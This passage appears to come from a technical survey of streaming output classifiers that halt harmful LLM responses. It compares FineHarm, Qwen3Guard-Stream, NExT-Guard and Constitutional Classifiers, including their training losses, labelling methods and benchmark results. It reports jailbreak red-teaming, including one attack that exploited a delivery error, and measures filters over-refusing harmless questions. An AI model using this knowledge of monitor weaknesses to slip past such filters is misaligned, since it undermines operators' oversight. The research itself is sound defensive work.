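For a prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.1 disturbs at most 1.2% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11%. A filter that halts whenever V falls below c has the same bound on its per-response false-positive rate. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the response or the number of checks, so with an exact score, frequent checking cannot push the rate of false halts above it. The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V. Among responses that end safely, these odds don't grow on average, so they rarely become large.

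This guarantee does not hold for learned scores. Einbinder and colleagues therefore used a separate set of safe responses to choose c so that the filter would intervene in at most a preset share of them. The table gives the share of responses that a Llama model classified as harmless in one of their comparisons.

| Test set | No steering | Controlled Decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Permitted intervention rate on safe responses |
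|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

Only the PKU-SafeRLHF gap between the two methods is clearly larger than the sampling error, and Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest setting from the main experiments. These gains came at thresholds that allowed interventions in 45% to 85% of safe responses (last column). That may be tolerable when an intervention means choosing another token, but a halting filter that stopped 45% of safe answers would be useless.

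Other proposals change the scores or the models that produce them. According to *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), SafeDecoding fine-tunes a copy of the model to be more cautious and combines the two models' next-token probabilities. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps existing steering methods but uses a score that weighs helpfulness against harm. It derives the weight from a safety constraint instead of using one set by hand.

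Backtracking is closer to halting. In CARE, the latest 40 tokens stay hidden in a buffer while a guard model checks the response every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the response, the software deletes the buffer, returns the language model to its earlier state and generates a replacement, up to five times. Hu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails prompts. Trying again left 10.1% of responses harmful. Asking the model to criticise what it had just written, starting with an apology, reduced this to 4.5%. Quality, measured as the win rate against GPT-4o, fell from 58.3% to 56.0%. The apology becomes part of the answer, so users can notice the change of direction, although Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to them.

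The average wait in CARE was 57 tokens per response, or about a second at 60 tokens a second. A larger buffer was a better use of waiting time than more attempts. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped reducing the share of harmful responses at around 4.5%, while larger buffers lowered it to about 1% at a total wait of 120 tokens.

A model can also learn to backtrack on its own. Earlier "reset" methods discard the whole response, which *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) considers wasteful when only one sentence in several pages is toxic. Its method, BSAFE, trains the model to go back to any point and replace what follows. This training can make ordinary answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), a model trained on BSAFE-style data won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model. The paper's alternative, in which the model names the type of violation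 and then the number of tokens to delete, won 49.4%. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies backtracking to software commands as a model writes them, and returns to the last part that obeys the rules. Deleting part of an unfinished command is harmless because the command hasn't run yet, but a chatbot's user may already have read a deleted sentence unless the operator holds back at least as many tokens as the model might delete.

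## Labelling partial responses and training open token-level filters

Public safety datasets usually give one label to a whole response, but a streaming classifier needs a label for every token. Li and colleagues built the FineHarm dataset to supply these labels. In one of its examples, the user asked the model to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to hack into someone's email and suggest a healthy breakfast, and the model did all four. The response as a whole is harmful, but that label doesn't separate the hacking steps from the poem before them or the omelette recipe after them.

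Paying people to mark individual tokens is expensive, and they often disagree. When the Qwen team built a timing test for its filter, it had annotators mark the first harmful sentence instead, citing low agreement on tokens in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The team still had to discard responses on which the annotators disagreed. Training takes many thousands of examples, so developers either generate finer labels automatically or find a way to do without them. (Yu and colleagues label the prefix at the end of each sentence, to match how often their filter checks.)

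### FineHarm: labelling individual words

Li and colleagues started with about 44,000 labelled responses, most from the WildGuard dataset. To get additional harmful responses, they ran prompts through an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 and labelled the results by a majority vote of three moderation systems.

They tried three ways to turn these into word labels. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave to each token, and labelled a token harmful if the gap was large. Another asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and labelled the deleted words. Li and colleagues read through the results and trusted neither. The method they kept works as follows:

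1. A language model splits the response into sentences and labels each one harmful or harmless.
2. The developers discard responses whose sentence labels contradict the overall label, such as a harmless response with a harmful sentence.
3. In each harmful sentence, software identifies the parts of speech and labels content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful. All other words count as harmless.

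One of their example sentences contains the phrase "detailed steps on how to physically harm a public figure". The third step labels "harm" as harmful, but also "steps", "public" and "figure". These labels are crude, but classifiers trained on them did best. A 1.5B-parameter model reached a macro F1 of 97.9 with this method, compared with 92.8 for the deletion method and 89.9 for the probability gap. These scores measure how well the model classifies whole responses, so they don't show that the labels pick out the right words.

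The second step probably made the dataset easier. Between the original collection and the finished dataset, the number of harmless responses fell by 45%, from 29,564 to 16,245, while the number of harmful ones fell by only 9%. The model labelling the sentences was instructed to mark any that were "harmful or sensitive", so a harmless answer about a sensitive subject could easily fail the consistency check. A streaming filter is most likely to halt these answers by mistake, and the test set comes from the same filtered data. Also, only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses are to innocent prompts.

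### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues trained a classifier called the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) on FineHarm. Its feature extractor, a Qwen2.5 model without the output layer, reads the prompt and the response so far and produces a list of numbers for each token. A small layer called the token scorer turns each list into a harmfulness score. During training, a second small layer, the holistic scorer, predicts the label of the whole response from the last token's numbers. This makes the feature extractor learn about whole responses as well as individual tokens. The developers remove the holistic scorer after training.

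The training loss has three parts:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok and L_hol are the cross-entropy losses of the two scorers, and α and β are weights. L_logic penalises contradictions between the scorers. If c_hol is the score for the whole response and c_tok is the highest token score in it, then

L_logic = −ln(1 − c_hol + c_hol·c_tok)

If the holistic scorer gives 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95 instead, the loss drops to 0.05. Li and colleagues also want a harmless response to have no harmful tokens, but the formula does almost nothing to enforce this. If the holistic scorer gives 0.1 and one token scores 0.95, the loss is only 0.005. So this term mainly pushes token scores up in harmful responses, and L_tok has to keep them down in harmless ones.

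The results for the 7B model fit this reading. Removing the logic loss reduced the share of harmful responses the model caught from 97.2% to 92.4% and the share of harmless responses it flagged from 2.3% to 0.7%. In the 1.5B model, removing the loss made both figures worse, which the formula doesn't explain.

The table compares SCM with the Qwen2.5 classifiers that Li and colleagues trained only on complete responses. All figures are macro F1 on FineHarm's test set. SCM flags a response once four tokens have scored above its threshold.

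| Model size | Full-response classifier on complete responses | Full-response classifier on prefixes | SCM on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

SCM recovers nearly all the accuracy that a full-response classifier loses on prefixes. At 1.5B parameters, it wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless responses, compared with 21% for the full-response classifier applied to prefixes. At 7B, SCM even beat the full-response classifier given complete responses, but that classifier was probably badly tuned, since it did worse than the 0.5B version.

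According to Li and colleagues, SCM detects harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It catches about half within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. The 18% average covers only harmful responses, because the filter has to read a harmless response to the end before clearing it. It also doesn't measure how much harmful text came out before detection. Detection at 18% would be too early for the email response, where the hacking steps come third, and late for a response that is harmful from its first line. Detection delay would distinguish these cases because it counts from the first harmful token.

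### Qwen3Guard-Stream: finding where the harm starts

The Qwen team labels the point at which a response becomes harmful. For each training response labelled unsafe or controversial, it tests the prefix ending at every token:

1. Several language models continue the prefix, and the full-response classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen judges the completed responses. The test flags the prefix if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
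2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the prefix alone and judges whether it is already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
3. The first token at which both tests flag the prefix becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

The team chose 85% because it matched human labels well in pilot experiments. They included the second test because models sometimes continue harmfully regardless of the prefix. In the poaching example, a prefix ending in "here is a step-by-step guide" might lead to a harmful response 95 times out of 100, but it contains no instructions yet. The larger model should label it safe, which moves the boundary to the first actual step.

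In the email response, Qwen's method labels the poem safe and everything from the hacking steps onwards unsafe, including the omelette, which FineHarm labels harmless. A filter that halts on time never reaches the omelette, but the labels still affect what the classifier learns. A classifier trained on Qwen's labels learns to keep its score high once harm has appeared, so it can still flag the response if it misses the first few harmful tokens. FineHarm's labels return to harmless between content words, so SCM has to count flagged tokens over the whole response.

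Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 model with two sets of small output layers, one for prompts and one for responses. Each set gives probabilities for the severity of the content and for the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. In training, the loss for a response is averaged over all its tokens, and the harm-type term applies only where the true label isn't "safe".

The three severity levels are safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial text is text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the operator's policy. Strict mode treats it as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. To find controversial examples, the team trained two models on half the data, making one stricter than the other by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The team then applied both models to the other half and labelled an example controversial when the two models gave different labels. It repeated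 the process with the halves swapped.

The filter comes in three sizes. The table gives average F1 scores on response benchmarks, first for the full-response version, then for the streaming version.

| Size | English | Chinese | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.0 → 79.2 | 84.9 → 81.9 | 74.2 → 70.6 |
| 4B | 83.7 → 81.8 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 78.1 → 75.5 |
| 8B | 83.9 → 81.1 | 87.1 → 85.0 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

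Streaming lowers scores by 1.8 to 3.6 points. The loss is larger on XSTest, at 3.8 to 6.5 points. The English and Chinese averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, so an operator who has to pick one mode should expect slightly lower scores.

Filters with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. When Wang and colleagues used the 0.6B filters to guard GPT-4o, the full-response version let through 30.3% of attacks and refused 17.1% of harmless questions, while the streaming version let through 17.2% of attacks and refused 28.4% of harmless questions. At its default settings, the 0.6B streaming version therefore blocks more of both, which is good or bad depending on the traffic. The 8B streaming version showed the opposite tendency, refusing 11.4% of harmless questions and letting through 24.0% of attacks.

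The filter also appears to fire too early in some cases. In the timing test, its first flag fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of the 813 harmful responses. Kavumba and colleagues found that the 8B version had fired by the end of that sentence in 89.9%. If both figures describe the same version and mode, the filter fired before the marked sentence in about 4% of the responses. Only 9% of the responses have a harmless sentence before the marked one, so the filter would have halted roughly four in ten of those too soon. This is a rough estimate from about 70 responses.

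Reasoning text is harder for the filter to classify: on 569 samples that included the model's written-out thinking, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

Qwen notes that the filter takes Qwen3 tokens as input, so an operator guarding a model with a different vocabulary has to convert the text to those tokens as it arrives.

### HaloGuard: writing responses with a known boundary

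Lenin and colleagues found that their first model mostly judged the prompt, so they built a corrective set of 106,043 responses. About half of the harmful ones turn harmful partway through, which was rare in the main training set. They generated these responses with the harmful passage at a known position, so they didn't have to estimate it afterwards. Training gives extra weight to the tokens near that position.

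Averaging the weights of the original model and the one trained on this corrective data raised the mean F1 on six response benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%. Some of that gain comes from choosing examples that the original model got wrong, so it doesn't measure the effect of exact boundaries alone. Artificial shifts to harmful content may also be more abrupt than those in real model responses, and a classifier could learn to rely on that abruptness.

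### NExT-Guard: no token labels

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that a good full-response classifier must already detect evidence of harm as it processes a response. They look for this evidence in the classifier's hidden activations instead of training the classifier to flag it at each token.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a token's activations into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from the few nonzero features. Many of the features each respond to one recognisable concept.

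To find the features connected with harm, Fang and colleagues run complete conversations labelled safe or unsafe through the classifier and record the highest value each feature reaches in each one. They then score feature j by

s_j = (mean in unsafe samples − mean in safe samples) / (SD in unsafe samples + SD in safe samples)

where SD is the standard deviation. A feature that averages 3.0 in unsafe samples and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.25, scores 2.5/1.25 = 2. If the standard deviations were four times as large, it would score only 0.5. The method keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. While a response streams, it multiplies each feature's value at the newest token by the feature's score and adds the results. The filter halts when the sum passes a threshold.

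*NExT-Guard*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, has "training-free" in its title. That description is accurate if a suitable autoencoder already exists. Fang and colleagues present reusing public autoencoders as the normal route, but report training one on the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Gen for their main experiments.

Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard beats the best supervised streaming filter by 6.4 points of F1 on prompts and 7.3 on responses. Much of that lead disappears when the Qwen filters are scored in strict mode. Fang and colleagues' scores for these filters are close to the loose-mode scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and strict mode does better on all but one of these benchmarks. The table compares the strict scores from that report with the scores that Fang and colleagues give. The prompt column averages three benchmarks, and the other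 three columns are response benchmarks.

| Filter | Prompts | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 90.8 | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, as tested against NExT-Guard | 84.4 | 63.2 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 92.3 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, as tested against NExT-Guard | 83.8 | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, strict | 90.7 | 67.6 | 86.0 | 83.1 |

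NExT-Guard leads the streaming filter's strict mode by only 0.1 points on prompts, and it trails the full-response classifier that it reads. On responses, its remaining advantage comes entirely from SafeRLHF. NExT-Guard may simply have picked up that dataset's criteria for unsafe content, since Fang and colleagues chose its features using training data from public safety datasets. Still, matching a supervised streaming filter on most benchmarks without any token labels is a respectable result.

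Another of their experiments weakens the original premise. Features from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model with no training as a safety classifier, gave F1 scores of about 80 to 85. General language models also seem to contain evidence of harm, so a filter might be able to read it directly from the guarded model, as activation probes do. The choice of layer matters more than safety-classifier training, since features from layer 9 scored about 20 points lower than those from layer 18.

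### Do token labels cause overfitting?

Fang and colleagues argue that training on token labels makes a filter overfit, so that it reacts to individual words instead of their meaning in context. In their examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an alarming word before anything harmful has appeared. They also had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses. The points where NExT-Guard halted were distributed much like the human marks, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM halted near the beginning more often.

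Early halts are a problem for these filters, and Wang and colleagues describe the same sensitivity to single words. The evidence that token labels cause the early halts is weaker. The timing comparison uses responses chosen because the harmful part was easy to locate. It also compares overall distributions, which could look similar even if a filter stops too early on half the responses and too late on the other half.

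Other explanations also fit. A classifier that has learned to classify the prompt, like the first HaloGuard model, will fire early regardless of its labels. Lenin and colleagues call this a prompt-driven false positive, and it can be recognised when the filter fires just as readily on a refusal. Model size also matters a lot. The 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream used the same labelling method, but the 8B version caused fewer than half as many refusals in tests by Wang and colleagues.

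A direct test would train the same model with and without token labels and compare the two on harmless text full of alarming words. Fang and colleagues come closest to this with a variant that generates token labels from its three best features and trains a classifier on those labels. It averaged 82.0 on responses, compared with 84.3 for the main method. The extra labels didn't help, but the difference of about two points is within the error margins they report for individual benchmarks.

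### Cost, noise and changes of policy

Fang and colleagues call token annotation prohibitively expensive, which is true of human annotation. FineHarm and Qwen3Guard-Stream both generate their token labels automatically instead. FineHarm's method needs little more than one request to a language model for each response. Qwen's needs far more computation because it generates and classifies several continuations of every prefix. With only four continuations per prefix, labelling a 400-token response means generating and classifying 1,600 continuations. NExT-Guard uses the response labels that public datasets already provide, and its main requirement is the autoencoder.

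All these methods inherit mistakes in the response labels. Qwen's automatic response labels, for example, scored just over 0.9 in F1 against human ones. Token labelling then adds more errors. FineHarm mislabels many words, but each mistake affects only that word. In Qwen's method, a boundary placed 50 tokens too early mislabels all 50. Requiring two tests to agree makes this less likely, although testing every prefix gives them many chances to both make a mistake on the same prefix. NExT-Guard uses no token labels, but its feature selection can't distinguish harmful text from text that merely accompanies it. If harmful responses often include "for educational purposes", a feature that responds to that phrase could be selected.

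Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to discuss overdose thresholds with nurses, which the original policy forbade. With FineHarm's method, the developer rewrites the instructions for labelling sentences, relabels the data and retrains. Li and colleagues recommend that companies do this with their own data. With Qwen's method, the developer first has to change the full-response classifier, because it judges the continuations, then find all the boundaries again and retrain the streaming version.

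Switching between strict and loose mode is much easier but gives little control over a policy like this. The effect depends heavily on the subject. Switching changes the 8B streaming filter's F1 by at most 1.5 points on the English response benchmarks, but it changes the score from 90.9 to 70.5 on a Chinese test of politically sensitive responses.

NExT-Guard should take the least work to adapt. The hospital would label some conversations under the new policy and recalculate the feature scores, with no retraining. This works only if the autoencoder has features that distinguish clinical advice from encouragement to overdose. Fang and colleagues say their approach allows instant adaptation to new threats, but their experiments, which vary the model and the layer, do not test a change of policy.

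### Why the published scores don't give a ranking

Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers report that its 8B version averages an F1 of 81.1 on English responses across seven benchmarks, using the better of strict and loose mode on each. Kavumba and colleagues measured an average of 80.4 across six benchmarks in strict mode, and Fang and colleagues measured 75.7 across three, apparently in loose mode. The differences between these averages are larger than many of the gaps between competing filters.

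SCM's scores vary even more. The 7B version has an F1 of 97.2 for harmful responses on FineHarm, where the test data was filtered and labelled in the same way as the training data. On the three response benchmarks used by Fang and colleagues, it scores between 59.8 and 83.4. Poor generalisation could explain part of this drop, but those benchmarks also follow different policies, and most of the full-response classifiers in the same comparison score below 65 on SafeRLHF.

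Fang and colleagues test all three approaches on the same data, so theirs is the most useful comparison available, apart from the question of Qwen's modes. But F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one number, and each filter runs at its own default threshold. An operator choosing a filter would need to compare all three on a sample of the operator's own traffic, labelled under the operator's own policy, with every filter set to halt the same share of harmless responses.

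## Value heads and cumulative scores in a fine-tuned classifier

Anthropic's output classifier of January 2025 learns to predict the label of the finished response from every prefix, so it needs no token labels to mark where the harm begins. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) changes how the scores at different positions enter the training loss, so that training resembles filtering a stream that can be halted only once.

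The policy covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was written as a "constitution", with one list of permitted topics and one of restricted topics. Language models without safety training wrote prompts and responses on topics from both lists, and other models translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety. In a later version of the system, adding the examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because they taught the classifiers what counted as harmless.

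### One number per token

At each token, a language model normally converts its activations into a score for every item in its vocabulary. A value head converts the same activations into one number:

z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A sigmoid turns the logit z_t into a score. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, which is typical of 8B open models, the head adds only 4,097 numbers to learn. Fine-tuning also adjusts the underlying model's weights.

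Scoring every token takes little compute because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A new token doesn't change earlier activations, so the classifier can store them and process only the newest token. Training is also efficient because one pass over a 900-token answer gives scores for all 900 prefixes.

Anthropic's input classifier, which checks the prompt, puts the conversation into a template that ends with a question about whether the content is harmful. The model then predicts the next words of the reply instead of using a value head. Sharma and colleagues trained both types of classifier to check prompts and outputs. The template version did better on both, though its lead was smaller on outputs. They suggest this is because it stays closer to the model's original training, adds no new weights that could overfit, and describes the task in the classifier's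 own prompt.

They kept the value head for outputs anyway because it made streaming simpler to build. In the template they published for prompted output classifiers, the question comes after the text, which is a drawback for streaming. The question is about 65 words long, or roughly 100 tokens, and a classifier that used the template at every token would have to process the question again each time. That adds about 90,000 tokens over a 900-token answer.

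### The loss, and two ways to score a prefix

The training loss for one response is

L = λ · L_next + Σ_t CE(y, p_t)

The label y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. CE is the cross-entropy loss, p_t is the classifier's score at position t, and the sum runs over every position. L_next is the loss for predicting the next token of the same text, and λ sets its weight. The L_next term helps the model keep its general knowledge of language while it learns to give a single yes-or-no answer.

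As written, the sum gives a 900-token response nine times the influence of a 100-token one. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent streaming filter, averages the loss within each response first, so all responses count equally.

The remaining choice is what to use for p_t. The direct score is the value head's output at that position:

p_t = σ(z_t)

The cumulative maximum is the highest output so far:

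p_t = max over τ ≤ t of σ(z_τ)

Suppose the value head gives the first five tokens of a response the scores below, and the threshold is 0.6.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The filter halts at the third token in both cases, because the running maximum first passes 0.6 when an individual score does. For a given set of weights, choosing between the running maximum and individual scores therefore doesn't affect when the filter halts, but the choice does change which weights the classifier learns.

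If the response is harmless, the direct score's drop to 0.30 at the fourth token gives a loss of only 0.36 there, even though a deployed filter would already have halted the response and the user would not benefit from the drop. The cumulative maximum keeps the loss at 1.05 for the fourth token and every later one, unless the score rises higher. Training therefore penalises an early false alarm more when it would have cut off more of a harmless answer.

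This can change the early scores a lot. Take the 100 responses about poaching that share their first 200 tokens, 20 of which go on to give the guide. Suppose they are all 900 tokens long and the classifier can tell the two groups apart perfectly after token 200. With direct scores, the best score for the shared opening is 0.2. With the cumulative maximum, a score of s on the opening also applies to the remaining 700 tokens of the 80 harmless responses. In the 20 harmful ones, the score rises to 1 once the guide begins, so a low early score does no further damage. Leaving out the next-token term, the total loss is

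20 · 200 · (−ln s) + 80 · 900 · (−ln(1 − s))

and its minimum is at s = 4,000/76,000, or about 0.05.

So the classifier learns to keep its score low until there is more evidence, which is usually what an operator wants from a filter that can't undo a halt. But the score no longer estimates the probability that the finished response will be harmful. That probability is still 0.2 for the poaching opening, so an operator who read the score of 0.05 as a 5% chance of harm would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

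The heavier penalty for false alarms also partly answers Kavumba and colleagues' objection to labelling openings such as "The" as unsafe. If a classifier also reads the prompt, and 95 of 100 responses to a given kind of prompt are harmful, the same calculation lowers the opening's score from 0.95 to 0.81, which is still high enough to halt the response at most thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier avoided this problem because it did not take the prompt as input.

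### Why training blends the two scores

It is hard to train the classifier with the cumulative maximum from the start. With direct scores, the loss at each token corrects that token's own score. With the cumulative maximum, the loss at the fourth token in the example depends only on the third token's score, so the third token's score is corrected twice and the fourth's isn't corrected at all. In a 900-token response whose highest score falls on the 12th token, 889 of the 900 losses act on that one score.

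Early in training, the value head's scores are close to random, so the highest one may well belong to a word like "the". If the response is harmful, the losses push that score further above the others. If the response is harmless, they push it down until another token has the highest score, and the whole correction then applies to that token instead. Sharma and colleagues warn that sending the gradient through only one position can make training unstable.

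Their solution is to start with the direct score and move gradually to the cumulative maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max over τ ≤ t of σ(z_τ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 three quarters of the way through training. In a run of 10,000 steps, it would be 0.5 at step 3,750 and 1 at step 7,500, leaving 2,500 steps with the cumulative maximum alone. When ω is 0.5, the score at the fourth token in the example is

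0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.475

The loss at that token now corrects both the third and the fourth scores. By the time the loss uses only the maximum, the highest-scoring token in a harmful response is more likely to be one that indicates harm.

### How strong the case for the maximum is

Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance and that the gradual change kept training stable, but give no figures for either finding. They also caution that they didn't test all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

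A year later, an Anthropic team that included several of the same researchers got better results with a different method. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes with the cumulative maximum, with the blended version, and with a loss that spreads its weight over several high-scoring positions. The third method let through the fewest attacks. The ranking may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers, because a linear probe is much simpler than a fine-tuned language model and the model underneath it doesn't change during training. Still, I would not assume that the blend is the best choice for a new classifier without testing it against the third method.

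Taking the maximum also means that one token can determine the score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes false alarms in streaming probes to this, since one alarming keyword can get a harmless exchange flagged. The proposed probe needs evidence from several stretches of text. Its developers report a 35.55% improvement over strong streaming baselines in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-positive rate. In principle, training with the cumulative maximum should discourage isolated spikes in harmless responses, because the penalty for a spike lasts until the end of the response. In harmful responses, though, one high score is enough to satisfy the training objective, and it is often easiest for the model to learn to produce that score at a keyword.

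Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, get a score that can only rise without using a maximum. Their detector, which reads the guarded model's activations, gives each token a hazard q_t. This is roughly the chance that the response turns harmful at that token if it hasn't already. The running risk is

R_t = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_t)

Hazards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 on three successive tokens give cumulative risks of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.595. Training compares the final risk with the response's label. Every token contributes to that risk, so training adjusts the hazards of all the tokens, not just the highest one.

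Because small hazards add up, TRACE can flag a long response in which no single token looks suspicious. A hazard of 0.001 at each of 900 tokens gives a final risk of 0.59, above TRACE's threshold of 0.5. On one of the two test sets, most of TRACE's false positives came from the longest fifth of harmless responses. The same was true of Kelp, which doesn't use this formula, so long responses may just be harder to classify. TRACE had a higher F1 than Kelp during streaming in five of six comparisons, but Garg and colleagues had to reimplement Kelp and could not reproduce some of its published results.

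ADTGuard changes the targets instead. During the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1. In later passes, the target is a weighted average of 1 and a profile based on where the classifier's own score rose in the previous pass, with less weight on the 1 as training continues. If the five scores in the table came from a harmful response, the rises (starting from zero) would be 0.02, 0.08, 0.55, 0 and 0.60. Dividing their running totals by the final total of 1.25 gives a profile of 0.02, 0.08, 0.52, 0.52 and 1.

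This estimates where the harm begins without token labels, but the estimate comes from the same classifier it is supposed to train. Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise harmful prompts and scores the first token of every answer to them at 0.95. Nearly all of the rise is then at the first token, so the refined target stays close to 1 throughout, and training on it would reinforce the classifier's mistake.

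### Results and costs in 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with input and output classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. They paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. No valid report described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to, but it relied on a delivery error that let text through after a classifier had flagged the response.

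To measure how much each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against the ordinary safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

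That is a useful result for a second line of defence, but it doesn't show how well the output classifier would work alone. The starting figure of 16% is also oddly low for a model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers often lacked the harmful details.

The prototype was also far too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing 44% of requests at random would only have cut the success rate from 14% to about 8%, so the classifiers were clearly detecting something. But a 0.5% success rate is much easier to reach when a system refuses nearly half of all traffic.

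The overhead figures usually quoted for Constitutional Classifiers come from a later version, for which Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and limited the policy to chemical weapons. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

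The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledges that the increase was not statistically significant. The effect is larger than this average for the people most likely to trigger the filter. In a sample of harmless chats about chemistry, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% that the model itself would have answered. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems. The false-positive rate also depends on how broad the policy is. It was about 1.74% on production traffic when Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the original, wider policy.

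Most of the 23.7% comes from reading prompts, so it is a poor measure of the compute a streaming output classifier uses. The estimate uses an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens per exchange. Both classifiers are the same size, and the response makes up only 3% of the text they read, so the output classifier accounts for roughly 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points.

That figure is probably too low for a real stream. For simplicity, Sharma and colleagues assumed that the output classifier reads each finished response at once, whereas a streaming classifier gets the tokens one at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Even if each token took five times as much compute time as a result, the output classifier would account for less than 4 points. The balance would be quite different for services with short prompts and long answers.

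### Exchange classifiers

A classifier that sees only the output can miss text whose meaning depends on the prompt. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, while the guarded model writes, it repeatedly checks the prompt together with the response so far, processing new tokens in batches. Caching avoids reprocessing the whole conversation at each check.

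Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier worked well as the exchange classifier without special training. This may be because the input template published in 2025 covers turns written by either the user or the AI, and explicitly includes "partial or truncated responses".

If the exchange classifier still uses a template like that one, batches also make sense as a way to limit the cost of the closing question. With a 100-token question and a batch of 25 tokens, a 900-token answer needs 36 checks and 3,600 extra tokens, instead of the 90,000 needed to check at every token. The disadvantage is that harmful text at the start of a batch has to wait for the rest of the batch before anything checks it. (Cunningham and colleagues don't give the batch size.)

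To compare the exchange classifier with their own version of the older system, the researchers paid people to attack both. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

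| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals in production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative compute cost | 100% | 150% |

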